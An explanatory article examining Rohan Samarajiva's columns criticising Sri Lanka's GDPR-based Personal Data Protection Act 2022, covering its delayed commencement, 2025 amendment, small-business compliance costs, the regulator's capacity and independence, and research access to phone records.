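# Rohan Samarajiva on data protection law and Sri Lanka's Personal Data Protection Act of 2022

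## Samarajiva, the European model and Sri Lanka's Act

Rohan Samarajiva is the founding chair of LIRNEasia, a think tank in Colombo that studies the policy and regulation of information and communication technology across emerging Asia. In newspaper columns he has argued that developing countries should not copy the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). His main example is Sri Lanka's Personal Data Protection Act, No. 9 of 2022 (the Act), which he described as the first of its kind in South Asia. Parliament passed the Act more than four years ago, but its main duties do not take effect until 1 January 2027.

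Samarajiva came to data protection having both used data and studied regulation. *Using Behavioral Big Data for Public Purposes* (Samarajiva and Lokanathan, 2016) discusses the policy questions that arise when governments and researchers use large records of people's behaviour. *Big data for development for the Global South* (Samarajiva, 2017) is a research agenda that presents the think tank LIRNEasia as a "pro-poor, pro-market" organisation. LIRNEasia has used mobile operators' call records, with names replaced by codes, to map poverty and changing land use in Colombo, so it has a direct interest in how freely such data can move. In a post written before a meeting of a privacy advisory group at UN Global Pulse, a United Nations data initiative, Samarajiva started from the position that only personally identifiable information needs "hard protection", and added that the meeting might change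 his mind.

### The terms of the law

The Act regulates the processing of personal data and created the Data Protection Authority (the Authority) as the regulator. Both "processing" and "personal data" are broad terms. The Authority's circular to ministries, *Application of PDPA in the Public Sector* (2026), explains personal data as any information that can directly or indirectly identify a human being. Processing includes collection, storage, retrieval, transmission, erasure and even arithmetic on the data. The data subject is the person whom the data are about. A controller decides why and how to process the data, and a processor handles them on a controller's behalf.

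Samarajiva used a wedding guest list to show where the law applies in the Daily FT's *Implications of data protection bill for individuals, businesses and innovation* (2021). A family that keeps the list on a computer holds personal data but has no duties under the law, because section 2(3) excludes data that an individual processes purely for household purposes. If the family gives the list to an event organiser, the law applies because a business now holds the names. The guests are data subjects in both cases.

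The organiser would be a controller or a processor depending on what it does with the list. Under section 22 of the Parliament of Sri Lanka's *Personal Data Protection Act, No. 9 of 2022* (2022), a processor works only on the controller's written instructions, and one that sets its own purposes becomes a controller for that processing. An organiser that wrote to the guests to advertise its services would probably become a controller for that use of the list.

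Controllers carry most of the duties. They need a lawful ground for processing data, such as the data subject's consent or a contract. The purpose specification rule requires them to collect data for a specified, explicit and legitimate purpose and not to use them in ways incompatible with it. The data must be accurate, secure and no more extensive than the purpose requires, and controllers may keep them in identifiable form only as long as that purpose lasts. Data subjects gain the right to see their data, have errors corrected, withdraw consent, have data erased in certain circumstances, and ask for a review of some decisions made entirely by machine.

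### Why outsourcing firms wanted a European law

Most of this follows the EU's GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. *Data Protection in Sri Lanka*, an overview by the law firm DLA Piper, describes the Act as "primarily inspired" by the GDPR and finds many of the definitions and rights similar. The GDPR likewise requires controllers to have a lawful ground and a stated purpose, to tell people what data they hold about them, and to correct or erase data on request in many cases. Some controllers must appoint a data protection officer, a qualified person who oversees compliance. The GDPR also covers organisations anywhere in the world that offer goods or services to people in the EU or analyse data about them, as Microsoft explains in its guide for customers.

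Sri Lanka's business process outsourcing firms do office work for clients abroad, and much of that work involves the personal data of the clients' customers and staff. The EU restricts the export of such data but allows free transfers to countries it has formally found to protect the data well enough, a status called adequacy. Samarajiva wrote that outsourcing firms lobbied for a GDPR-like law so that Sri Lanka would gain this status. He described adequacy as something a country must have before its firms may handle European data at all. That is an overstatement, because European law also allows transfers under approved contracts and other safeguards.

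He named no firms and cited no documents for the lobbying, so the claim depends on his word, though LIRNEasia took part in the consultations and was well placed to know. The Act's preamble is consistent with his account but does not prove it. It lists the growth of the digital economy and "interoperability" with other countries' data protection rules among its reasons for the law.

### From first draft to deferred start

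By Samarajiva's account, drafting began in January 2019 and went through several rounds of consultation. The government released a framework in June 2019 and a revised draft in September. The Sri Lanka Gazette did not publish the *Personal Data Protection Bill* (2021) until 25 November 2021. Parliament then passed it quickly, after making significant changes on the floor of the House. LIRNEasia's *Evaluating Policy Influence with Process Tracing* (2022) gives the date of passage as 9 March 2022.

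The Speaker certified the Act on 19 March. Only section 1, which contains the title and the timetable, took legal effect that day, although an official notice, the Parliament of Sri Lanka's *The Hon. Speaker endorses a trio of Bills* (2022), announced that the Act had come into force.

The bill had let the minister decide when most provisions would start, without a deadline. The Act required most Parts to begin between 18 and 36 months after certification, which meant by March 2025 at the latest. The rules on unsolicited messages had a separate window of 24 to 48 months. The government started with the regulator, bringing Part V into operation from 17 July 2023 and appointing a chairman and board that August. The Sri Lanka Gazette's *Order under subsection (3) of section 1* (2024), issued on 8 January 2024, set dates for other Parts. According to the Data Protection Authority's *Personal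 Data Protection Act dates of operation announced*, the date for the Parts on the Authority's staff and funds and on general matters was 1 December 2023, which had already passed. The date for the duties, rights and penalties was 18 March 2025, at the end of the permitted window.

On 14 March 2025, four days before the duties were to begin, the government cancelled that start date through the Sri Lanka Gazette's *Order under Subsection (3) of Section 1* (2025). Three days later the Cabinet approved a bill to amend the Act. The Data Protection Authority said in *Cabinet nod for Personal Data Protection Amendment Bill* (2025) that the changes were essential before the Act began to operate and would allow "greater technology choices".

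The government issued the *Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Bill* (2025) in the Sri Lanka Gazette on 27 March, and the minister presented it to Parliament on 8 May. The bill had its third reading on 21 October and became law with the Speaker's certificate on 30 October, according to the Ministry of Mass Media's *Speaker endorses the certificate on Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Bill* (2025).

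The resulting statute, the Parliament of Sri Lanka's *Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Act, No. 22 of 2025* (2025), gives controllers one month to answer a data subject's request, normally free of charge, and loosens the rules on sending data abroad. It also abolishes the deadlines for bringing the Act into force, so the minister may now start any provision on any date. The government needed that power because the 36-month limit had run out in March, before the main Parts had taken effect.

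President Anura Kumara Dissanayake, who is also Minister of Digital Economy, first used it in July 2026. The Sri Lanka Gazette's *Order under subsection (3) of Section 1* (2026) sets 1 January 2027 as the start date for some of the outstanding provisions but not others.

| Provisions | Subject | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1 | Title and start dates | In force since 19 March 2022 |
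| Sections 2 and 3 | Scope, and priority over other laws | Start on 1 January 2027 |
| Part I | Duties in processing personal data | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Part II | Rights of data subjects | No start date |
| Part III | Controllers and processors, including transfers abroad | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Part IV | Unsolicited messages | No start date |
| Part V | The Authority | In force since 17 July 2023 |
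| Parts VI, VIII, IX and X | The Authority's staff and fund, general matters, definitions | In force since 1 December 2023 |
| Part VII | Penalties | No start date |

In December 2026, Sri Lanka has a data protection regulator but no operative duties for it to enforce. The Authority calls the January provisions the core compliance framework, according to the Daily FT's *Data protection compliance regime takes effect on 1 Jan. 2027* (2026), and has urged companies to review their contracts and safeguards before they begin. The law firm Neelakandan & Neelakandan points out in *Data Protection in Transition* (2026) that controllers will have duties from January, but data subjects will not yet have their statutory rights to see or erase their data, and the Authority will not yet be able to impose the Act's fines of up to 10 million rupees. The rights and fines may follow within a year of January.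 Fernando (2026), in *PDPA enforcement to begin within a year from Jan. 2027*, reported that the ministry's secretary planned to begin enforcement by then, after six to eight months of building up staff and skills.

The delay makes Samarajiva's predictions hard to judge. No small business has yet borne the cost of complying, and no researcher has lost access to data because of a duty in force. The slow start seems to support his remark that Sri Lanka writes good laws but seldom implements them well, though the postponement was not simply neglect, since the government spent part of it relaxing the transfer rules, as he had asked.

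### His columns and their thesis

Samarajiva made his case in three texts. The first was the Daily FT column of 7 December 2021, twelve days after the bill came out. The second was a version for The Wire, an Indian news site, published while the law was still a bill. India was preparing its own data protection law, and he offered the Sri Lankan effort as a source of lessons. The third, the Daily FT's *Personal Data Protection Act passed* (2022), appeared on 22 March 2022, three days after the Speaker certified the Act. The texts share whole passages, so the differences between them are a fair guide to what he changed his mind about.

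All three contain the same thesis. The best law, he wrote, is the one "most appropriate for the local conditions" rather than the technically optimal one. By local conditions he meant a Treasury unlikely to fund a capable regulator, many thousands of very small businesses, and an artificial intelligence industry that did not yet exist and so had nobody to lobby for it. He argued that a country in that position could carry out the formalities of European regulation in the hope of an adequacy finding and get little real protection.

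He did not oppose data protection as such. The first column opens with the harm that leaked medical records could do, then discusses companies that hide data breaches to protect their reputations. He also credited the drafters, especially for dropping the compulsory registration of controllers, which he regarded as part of the European model. In The Wire he suggested that such "creative adaptation" might not be enough. By March 2022 he had seen the floor amendments, which met some of his objections about transfers and the regulator's independence. He called them commendable but still concluded that "this law does not meet that test".

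Hardly anyone would defend a law unsuited to local conditions, so Samarajiva's argument depends on factual claims about what compliance costs a small firm, what the Treasury will pay for, and which uses of data the purpose rule blocks. In his columns, these claims are mostly forecasts. He supports them with examples, such as a cake supplier with a spreadsheet of customers' birthdays, and gives few figures.

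### LIRNEasia's earlier line and its part in the drafting

The scepticism predates the bill. LIRNEasia's post *Finally, a voice to balance the discussion on big data* (November 2016) called Europe the source of "data protection absolutism" and expressed regret that Thailand and Indonesia were about to follow its model. The voice in the title belonged to Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, who had said that Germany might have to "give a little" on data minimisation, the principle of collecting no more data than a task requires. Section 7 of Sri Lanka's Act later included a version of that principle.

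On 19 May 2018, days before the GDPR began to apply, LIRNEasia published *Why cut and paste will not work for national data protection legislation* (2018). A remark by Microsoft officials, which seemed to imply that the regulation could apply in Sri Lanka too, had prompted the post. The post granted that countries doing business with Europe had to pay special attention to the GDPR, but it objected to copying a text that "bears the marks of its birth", a deliberately ambiguous series of compromises among European interests.

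Neither post carries Samarajiva's name, so they are safer to read as LIRNEasia's position than as his own words. But they show that the organisation he chaired opposed wholesale borrowing before drafting began in Colombo, when there were no Sri Lankan clauses to object to.

LIRNEasia also sent the government written comments on the proposed framework in July 2019. It linked to them again when it reposted the first column in December 2021, in *Implications of data protection bill for individuals, businesses and innovation* (2021). Samarajiva therefore took part in the consultation as well as criticizing its result, and he has stayed in the discussion since. LIRNEasia's *privacy Archives* list him on an Asian Development Bank panel with the Authority's chairman on 15 October 2025, six days before the amendment's third reading.

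In November 2022 LIRNEasia published its study of what its comments had achieved. The study uses process tracing, the method named in its title, which means looking for evidence of each step between a supposed cause and its effect, in this case between LIRNEasia's written comments and the wording of the Act. It also covers press coverage of LIRNEasia's interventions. LIRNEasia was assessing its own work and had a reason to find that it had mattered. Samarajiva's praise for the drafters' openness to early input also comes from within LIRNEasia. A comparison of the bill with the Act confirms that the text changed between November 2021 and March 2022, but other people commented too, and the comparison can't establish whose advice the drafters took.

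## Compliance costs for small organisations and the capacity of the regulator

Samarajiva's complaints about cost and about the regulator form a single argument. Laws modelled on the GDPR place duties on controllers of every size, including traders with a spreadsheet of customers, who cannot absorb the expense as a bank can. A regulator without money or staff will not make thousands of such traders comply. In his March 2022 column for the Daily FT, he predicted "selective disregard of the law, condoned by the Authority", and suggested that well-crafted laws badly implemented "may be worse than bad laws".

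He had explained the danger in the Daily FT the previous December, while discussing the registration of controllers. He wrote that laws people ignore breed disrespect for the law. A firm that has ignored the rules without trouble also becomes vulnerable when its customers' data leak, because it then has to deal with the regulator and may face several charges at once.

### The cake supplier and the gas-cylinder deliverer

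Samarajiva's December column gives the example of a cake supplier who keeps regular customers' birthdays, addresses and preferences in a spreadsheet. His example in March was a micro-entrepreneur who delivers gas cylinders and maintains a customer database. He wrote that each would have to appoint a suitably qualified data protection officer, which he called "totally unrealistic" for the gas deliverer.

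He was almost certainly wrong about the officer. Section 20 of the bill, as printed in the Gazette of Sri Lanka's *Personal Data Protection* (2021), already limited the duty, and Parliament kept the same limits in the Act. They covered:

- ministries, government departments and public corporations
- organisations whose core activities require regular and systematic monitoring of people, on a scale to be set by regulations
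- organisations whose core activities consist of processing special categories of data, such as health or religion, again on a scale to be set by regulations
- organisations whose core activities consist of processing that creates a risk of harm to data subjects' rights

A cake supplier's core activity is making and selling cakes, and the spreadsheet only supports it. The deliverer's case is even simpler because a list of names, addresses and orders contains no sensitive data.

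The cake supplier does have a problem that Samarajiva did not mention, because its list of birthdays will probably include children's. The Act treats data about anyone under 16 as a special category (the bill set the age at 18). Holding such data would not by itself require an officer, because the supplier's core business and small scale still matter. But a controller needs a ground from a separate list, Schedule II, to process special categories, and performing a contract is not on it. A supplier who records a seven-year-old's name and birthday would normally need a parent's consent and proof of it.

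His reading had some support in the last of the four categories, which set no minimum scale. A cautious lawyer could have told a fairly small firm that its processing carried some risk of harm. In 2025, the Parliament of Sri Lanka amended the category to cover only the types of processing that the Authority identifies in guidelines. The amendment also removed public corporations from the list and allowed an outside contractor to serve as the officer, which is cheaper for a small firm than hiring one.

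The other duties have no exemption for small businesses. Section 12 of the Act, as passed in 2022, requires every controller to run a "Data Protection Management Programme". The controller must keep catalogued records of how it meets its obligations, set up internal oversight, handle complaints and update the programme after periodic reviews. The programme should reflect the scale and sensitivity of the processing, so a cake supplier's version could be short. Schedule V lists thirteen items of information for controllers to give people when collecting their data, although several apply only in particular circumstances. Once the rules on marketing messages take effect, a supplier who texts customers before their birthdays to advertise cakes will need their prior consent and must explain in each message how to opt out.

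Samarajiva also counted obtaining informed consent among the costs of compliance. The Act offers easier grounds for holding the data of ordinary adult customers. The gas deliverer can hold an address because the delivery contract requires it, or because the deliverer has a legitimate interest in keeping a client's record.

A fair restatement of his point would therefore leave out the data protection officer and refer only to the paperwork. A sole trader would have to write a notice, keep some records and answer occasional requests. This would take some hours and perhaps a lawyer's template. That is much less of a burden than employing someone qualified, but still a real one for a business that has never had a written policy.

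### Evidence on cost, and the case for a benefit

Research on the GDPR supports the claim that such laws burden small firms more than large ones. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies in many countries by their exposure to the European market. It estimated that the regulation cut exposed companies' profits by about 8% and their sales by about 2%. Small technology firms' profits fell by roughly twice the average, while large technology companies were hardly affected. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and colleagues, 2024) used records from a cloud computing provider to estimate that the GDPR raised the cost of data for European firms by about 20% on average.

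These results provide little evidence about a cake supplier in Colombo, because they cover firms that sell to Europeans or run their business on cloud computing, under a regulation with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. The Sri Lankan firms most like them are software and outsourcing companies, which, by Samarajiva's account, lobbied for the law.

Such firms also have the most to gain. Section 21 of the Act allows controllers to use only processors that provide proper safeguards and accept a binding contract, so a small payroll or call-centre company that can show good practice is easier for a bank or a foreign client to hire. The Act's preamble also gives consumer trust as a reason for the law, without estimating its value. The benefit is plausible for a firm that sells data services to other businesses, but much weaker for the gas deliverer, whose customers are unlikely to choose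 a supplier by its privacy notice.

Europe has moved towards lighter rules for smaller firms. Article 30 of the GDPR requires controllers to keep records of their processing but exempts organisations with fewer than 250 employees. The exemption is narrow because it does not cover processing that is more than occasional, such as the regular use of a customer list. In May 2025 the European Commission proposed to extend the exemption to organisations with fewer than 750 employees, and to require records from them only where the processing is likely to create a high risk. Section 12 of Sri Lanka's Act has no such exemption. Its record-keeping rules are therefore stricter towards small firms than Europe's, and Samarajiva could have made a stronger argument from this than from the rules on data protection officers.

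### Why he welcomed the end of registration

Samarajiva wrote that jurisdictions following the European model require every entity covered by the law, large or small, to register with the regulator and renew periodically, usually for a fee. The regulator can use the register to see whom it supervises and where to inspect or serve papers. But registration covers so many organisations, and is so much trouble, that many small ones never sign up. The Sri Lankan drafters left registration out. Samarajiva thought the saving for "many thousands" of small enterprises was well worth the occasional difficulty of finding one, and pointed out that a complaint form could ask for the offender's address.

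This is good policy, but Samarajiva praised the drafters for adapting the GDPR when on this point they were following it. The European directive of 1995 required controllers to notify the regulator of their processing. The GDPR replaced that directive and dropped the general duty to notify, which, according to recital 89, created administrative and financial burdens without always improving protection. Controllers now keep their own records instead. Some countries still require a form of registration under national law. In Britain, for example, most controllers pay the regulator an annual fee. Samarajiva appears to have mistaken such national rules, or the older directive, for the current European model.

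The Act does keep two small registers. Controllers that must have a data protection officer have to send the officer's contact details to the Authority, as the GDPR requires. Parliament also added to the bill a power to license certain providers of identity management services and charge them for the licence.

Dropping registration deprives the Authority of fees, a drawback that Samarajiva recognised but did not weigh. Such fees fund regulators in many countries, and without them the Authority depends mainly on the Treasury, which he expected to provide little money. He listed Britain's regulator as one of only three in Europe with a budget of 25 million euros or more, and it draws most of its data protection income from the fee on controllers. A fee on large companies alone would have raised money without charging small businesses such as the cake supplier.

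### The budget benchmark

In December 2021 Samarajiva cited a New York Times report that every data protection authority in Europe except those of Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom had an annual budget below 25 million euros. Since European authorities were slow and short of skilled staff, he concluded that an efficient regulator would need at least 25 million euros a year, or more than 5 billion Sri Lankan rupees. He doubted that the Treasury would provide "even a fraction" of that.

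The inference does not hold, because the figure describes what most European governments were paying and not how much would have been enough. An authority with 15 million euros might be slow because it needs 16 million or because it needs 60 million. The three exceptions also serve some of the largest populations in Europe and pay European salaries.

By March 2022 Samarajiva was also using California's new privacy agency as a benchmark. It was to receive 10 million dollars in its first year, and he described its remit as narrower than the GDPR's. He now estimated that an efficient authority would cost about 10 million dollars, or 2.5 billion rupees. This was equivalent to about 9 million euros, down from his estimate of 25 million euros fifteen weeks earlier. He did not mention the change.

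California is a better comparison because its agency was also new, but the reasoning has the same weakness. A first-year budget shows what legislators granted to an agency that had not yet proved it could do the job. Adjusting for population alone (about 39 million in California and 22 million in Sri Lanka) would reduce the figure to about 5.6 million dollars, and adjusting for Sri Lankan salaries would reduce it much further.

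The Wire wrongly converted the benchmark of 25 million euros to "over Rs 25 crore", which is 250 million rupees, since a crore is 10 million. The correct figure was more than 200 crore in Indian rupees and more than 500 crore in Sri Lankan rupees. In the same passage, Samarajiva doubts that India or Sri Lanka would provide even a fifth of the sum. An Indian reader would have taken a fifth to be 5 crore, a trivial amount for a national regulator, when he meant more than 40 crore.

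As a rough check, 2.5 billion rupees a year divided among the 50 or so people the Authority has planned for is 50 million rupees each, many times what a Sri Lankan public body pays its senior officials. Samarajiva could reply that 50 people are too few for a country of 22 million, and he may be right. But that argument would need an estimate of the work and the staff required, which neither column contains.

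### Staff, rules and enforcement up to late 2026

Samarajiva's forecast of a weak regulator did not depend on the benchmark, and the Authority's first three years largely support it. Almost two years after the board took office, the Authority still had an acting director-general and was recruiting for about 42 posts, according to the Parliament of Sri Lanka's *Report of the Sectoral Oversight Committee on Science, Technology and Digital Transformation* (2025). In June 2025, the committee expected full staffing within three to four months.

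The Data Protection Authority of Sri Lanka could not recruit until it had rules defining the posts. Its *Personal Data Protection (Cadre Positions and Scheme of Recruitment) Rules* (2025) did not appear in the Gazette until 2 October. The Act had given the Authority 24 months from July 2023 to make its first rules, but the chairman signed these ten weeks after that period ended. The amendment passed that October extended the limit to 36 months. The Authority then advertised for a director-general and other staff. In its announcement, *Sri Lanka Data Protection Authority (DPA) announces new leadership positions*, it described the posts as essential to setting up its secretariat.

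A permanent director-general, Dimuth Bhashitha Atapattu, started on 5 March 2026. He came from the Sri Lanka Administrative Service, the senior civil service (Daily FT, *Dimuth Bhashitha Atapattu appointed Director General of Data Protection Authority*, 2026). In April the deputy minister of digital economy told Fernando that the Authority had recruited nearly 50 people and would focus at first on teaching institutions about their obligations (*DPA Secretariat to commence operations by next month*, 2026). The Authority was still hiring in May, when it advertised for an assistant director of finance (Data Protection Authority of Sri Lanka, 2026).

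Samarajiva had warned in The Wire that government-wide rules might stop the regulator from paying the right salaries. Section 37 of the Act partly addresses this by letting the Authority create posts and set pay regardless of other laws, but another section still requires the finance minister's agreement on pay. The recruitment plans went through both the Attorney General's Department and the Department of Management Services, which approves posts across government. Those approvals caused at least part of the delay, and a larger budget would not have removed the need for them.

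Parliament also responded to the shortage of capacity by giving the regulator less to do. Under the original Act, controllers planning certain risky kinds of processing had to send the Authority an assessment of the likely impact, and could consult it beforehand if they could not reduce the risk. The amendment requires them to send the assessment only when the Authority asks, and removes the consultation procedure. The oversight committee said the change to impact assessments was meant to spare the Authority unnecessary work and delay. This is the kind of adjustment to local conditions that Samarajiva wanted, although it also means the Authority will see fewer risky projects before they begin.

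Skilled people are scarce outside the Authority too. The Daily FT's *CICRA certifies 141 Data Protection Officers in Sri Lanka* (2026) reported on a June ceremony for officers certified by CICRA, a Colombo training company. In an August circular, the Data Protection Authority of Sri Lanka (2026) reminded ministries and departments that they must appoint officers, and encouraged other public institutions to assess whether they need one. The Daily FT's November column *A circular can appoint a Data Protection Officer* (2026) objected that giving someone the title by circular does not give them the skill. The shortage Samarajiva foresaw for gas deliverers is therefore more pressing in government offices, which have no exemption based on scale.

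The Authority has had no duties to enforce so far. From January it will be able to hold inquiries and issue binding directives, including orders to stop processing or pay compensation, because section 35 belongs to a Part already in force. At first, it will not be able to back these directives with fines.

The order of the enforcement steps also weakens Samarajiva's warning about a small firm facing several charges after a breach. The Authority can fine a firm only for disobeying a directive, and it must hold an inquiry and give the firm a hearing before issuing one. In setting the amount of a fine, it must consider the gravity of the breach and the number of people affected. A small trader who cooperates therefore faces little risk of a fine. Contesting a fine is difficult, however, because section 38 requires anyone appealing to deposit the full amount in cash and prove that they complied.

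### How independent the Authority is

The bill would have created a regulator with hardly any independence. It let the minister designate an existing government-controlled body as the Authority and pass on directions from the Cabinet, and it gave the Authority no fund of its own. The floor amendments removed the clause on Cabinet directions and made the Authority a separate legal body run by a board of five to seven members. They also gave it its own fund, which can receive fees and grants as well as money voted by Parliament.

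Samarajiva commended the change but put the word "independent" in quotation marks, because the 20th Amendment to the Constitution had concentrated appointments to independent commissions in the President's hands. Parliament reversed much of that amendment in October 2022, but the Act itself lets the President appoint the Authority's board and choose its chairperson. The President may also remove the chairperson if he gives reasons. The minister reviews the Authority's performance and must approve its rules before they take effect. In turn, the minister needs the Authority's agreement to make regulations under the Act.

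Dissanayake holds both offices, so one person now has all these powers. The Ministry of Digital Economy (2025) lists the Authority among the institutions under it. The list also includes the Department for Registration of Persons, which issues national identity cards, and Sri Lanka Telecom, both of which the Authority will have to supervise.

The regulator's independence matters most for state databases. Samarajiva returned to these in *Is Personally Identifiable Information safe in the hands of the State?* (Daily FT, 2026), where he discussed how electoral registers were used to find and attack Tamil households in the pogrom of July 1983. He wrote that the attackers probably used photocopies of the district lists that candidates could buy, so computers were not to blame. He argued that critics of the planned digital identity system should identify the real problem before asking the government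 to halt it. If the danger lies in who can obtain the lists, as his account suggests, protection depends on a regulator willing to confront officials and political parties.

In a letter the Daily FT published in May as *Withdraw DPA (amendment) Bill placed on Gazette in March* (2025), civil society organisations asked Dissanayake to withdraw the 2025 amendment bill. The oversight committee considered the bill three weeks later. Its report lists officials from the Authority, the Attorney General's Department and the Legal Draftsman's Department as participants, but nobody from outside government. Parliament adopted the bill unanimously that October.

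## Consent, stated purposes and access to data for research, AI and journalism

Samarajiva also objected to the substance of the Act, and money and staff for the Authority would not resolve that objection. He argued that the law rests on two principles, informed consent and purpose specification, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in its 1980 privacy guidelines. They date from a time when people mostly handed over data by filling in forms. Much of today's data is transaction-generated, meaning it is a by-product of using a service. For example, a mobile operator records who called whom, when and through which tower so that it can bill for the call.

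### The case against consent

In his 2017 research agenda, Samarajiva asked whether a subscriber gives the operator a call record, the operator collects it, or the two produce it together. He also asked at what point anyone could consent to it, and whether analysing the records to manage the network counts as a secondary use. He feared that a strict ban on secondary use would let only the operator use the data it had helped to produce.

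In a December 2021 Daily FT column, Samarajiva argued that most people do not read consent notices because reading them all would leave little time for anything else, so a company can satisfy the law by putting broad wording into its customer contracts without any real agreement. He also argued that these contracts cannot cover new research uses that nobody has thought of yet. A post in LIRNEasia's archive on transaction-generated data compared consent rules for such data to the old requirement that a man with a flag walk in front of early motor cars.

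Samarajiva is right about the notices. CGAP, a group that works on financial services for poor people, also observes in *Data Protection and Financial Inclusion* that virtually nobody reads online terms. But this can also be an argument for stricter rules, since people who cannot protect themselves by reading a notice may need limits that apply regardless of what they have agreed to.

His argument about broad contract wording was weaker. Under the Act, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Schedule III also requires a request for consent to be in plain language and separate from the rest of a document. A vague clause deep in a phone contract would probably fail these requirements, although an understaffed regulator might never check. Consent is also only one of six grounds for processing ordinary personal data, so calling it a core principle of the Act overstates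 its role.

Samarajiva preferred controls on how organisations use data after collecting it. In *Draft Code of Conduct for Third-Party Use of Big Data* (2014), he proposed a voluntary code to make it cheaper for mobile operators to release data for public and commercial purposes. In his 2017 agenda, he argued that it is hard to harm individuals through data that nobody can connect to them.

Phone records are easy to connect to people. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye and colleagues studied the records of 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. Samarajiva accepted that combining data can reveal identities. LIRNEasia has since explored artificial call records that keep the broad patterns of the real ones, according to its *CDR Archives*.

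### Whether the phone-records research could proceed

Samarajiva, with LIRNEasia's work in mind, asked whether researchers would still get phone records once the law applied. Lokanathan (2013) reported in *Leveraging Mobile Network Big Data for Development in Sri Lanka* that the think tank had negotiated access to data from several operators with about 10 million subscribers combined.

Samarajiva, Lokanathan and colleagues (2015), in *Big Data to Improve Urban Planning*, studied Colombo using mobile phone records. They used activity between 9 pm and 5 am to estimate where each SIM card's user lived, and activity between 10 am and 3 pm to estimate where the user worked. Commuters made up 47% of the city's daytime population. They also grouped phone towers by their daily pattern of use. Towers in commercial areas were busiest around midday and quiet at weekends, while those in residential areas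 peaked at about 7 pm all week. The resulting map showed that businesses had spread far beyond the zones in the city's master plans.

The poverty research combined phone records with satellite data. In *Informing Public Policy with Machine Learning*, Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2025) trained models to rank areas by poverty and reported that the models correctly identified 22 of the 25 poorest divisions at the second-lowest level of local administration. If an aid programme could reach only 200 of the smallest divisions, the models would identify more than twice as many of the poorest as the best simple method tested.

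Such a project would probably be lawful under the Act. The poverty study used data aggregated by phone tower, which may not be personal data at all if nobody can trace them to a subscriber. The commuting study needed the movements of individual SIM cards under coded names. The Act treats replacing names with codes as a security measure and does not exempt the result, so it is safer to assume that the law applies. The project would then have to meet four requirements:

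- **Purpose.** Section 6(2) provides that further processing for scientific research or statistics is not incompatible with the original purpose, provided that the controller keeps the data secure. The operator would not have to name the study when a customer signs up.
- **Lawful ground.** Schedule I has no ground specifically for research. The operator and LIRNEasia could rely on legitimate interests, unless the subscribers' interests override them. A study for a government department could also use the ground for public tasks. Special categories, such as data about children, do have a research ground in Schedule II.
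- **Notice.** Controllers must normally tell people about a new use of their data. Schedule V waives this for research where it would take disproportionate effort, but they must protect people's rights in other ways, for example by publishing the information. The waiver suits LIRNEasia, which has no phone numbers, better than an operator that can text all its customers.
- **Impact assessment.** Section 24 requires a written assessment before systematic monitoring of telecommunication networks or extensive profiling, and a study of millions of people's movements would probably need one.

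Samarajiva's column mentioned the research exceptions but argued that the purpose rule narrowed them. Section 6(2), however, prevents the purpose rule from blocking qualifying research.

The greater obstacle is that the Act does not oblige operators to share their records. In 2015, long before the bill, Samarajiva and his colleagues wrote that operators were reluctant to share because they feared losing a competitive advantage or suffering a public-relations disaster after a leak, and did not want the expense of coding the data and managing confidentiality agreements. The 2025 poverty study still used records from 2013, perhaps partly because the latest census available for checking the results dated from 2012, but LIRNEasia describes its whole collection as largely from 2013. The Act may make operators more cautious by adding legal work and, eventually, the risk of a fine. The Authority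 could reduce that caution by endorsing a code like the one Samarajiva drafted, since promoting self-regulation is one of its functions.

His argument is stronger for businesses. A start-up that wants an operator's records to train a commercial product may not qualify as doing scientific research, a term the Act does not define. Unlike the GDPR, the Act also does not explain how to decide whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one. The operator can analyse its own customers' data much more easily, so the rule does favour companies that already hold large amounts of data. A post in LIRNEasia's *behavioral TGI Archives* made this point about Facebook, which protected users by removing outside data brokers but also strengthened its own position. But Facebook had good reason to restrict outsiders, because an academic had collected data on tens of millions of its users through a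 personality quiz and passed them to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

### Section 18 and the 300 job applicants

Section 18 lets people ask a controller to review a decision made solely by automated processing. Samarajiva imagined an employer with 300 applications for one post. If junior staff draw up the shortlist, or use software with some human involvement, a rejected applicant has no right to a review. If software does all the screening, which he thought "arguably more objective", the employer must be ready to review its decision on request.

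Most rejected applicants would probably not have this right. It covers only decisions that have, or are likely to have, an "irreversible and continuous impact" on a person's legal rights and freedoms, and few people have a legal right to be shortlisted by a private company. The section also exempts decisions based on consent and, except for special categories of data, those necessary for entering into a contract. An employer could argue that screening is necessary for entering into an employment contract. The amendment bill in the Sri Lanka Gazette of March 2025 added constitutional rights to the test, which could help applicants for government jobs because the Constitution guarantees equal treatment by the state.

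Samarajiva also objected that section 18 imported a requirement to explain decisions. He cited Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, who questioned why a machine's decisions should have to be explained better than people can explain their own. For example, a woman can pick out her husband in a photograph without being able to list the steps she took.

Section 18 requires a review and does not mention explanation. The provision closest to what Varian criticised is in Schedule V, which requires controllers to tell people about such automated decisions when collecting their data and to give "reasonably meaningful information about the logic involved". An employer could probably comply by describing what the software screens for and how the result affects an application, without reconstructing how the model scored each candidate. The duty to inform starts in January and the right to a review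 does not, so for a time applicants may learn that software will screen them but be unable to ask for a review.

In 2017 Samarajiva had accepted that concern about secret decisions was "intuitively correct for credit reports". He objected to extending the same remedies to data such as the temporary records in a phone tower, where notifying thousands of people would achieve little. Screening job applicants is much more like credit reporting, because a particular person can lose an opportunity through an error.

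### Innovation and the European example

Jayantha Fernando, who chaired the drafting committee and was legal director of the government's Information and Communication Technology Agency, had responded in 2019 to the charge that the law would stifle innovation. Biyagamage (2019), in *Data protection law will not stifle innovation*, reported that he admitted international privacy guidelines tended to stifle innovation by businesses and start-ups. But he argued that precise rules on collecting and sharing data would give businesses the clarity to begin new activities. He also pointed out that the draft set a fixed cap on fines.

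Clear rules help a company that already has data or a contract to obtain them, but not an outsider whom the data holder refuses. The committee included staff from two mobile operators, Dialog and Mobitel, but nobody from a start-up or research institute. This fits Samarajiva's complaint that the outsourcing firms had lobbyists and future AI companies did not.

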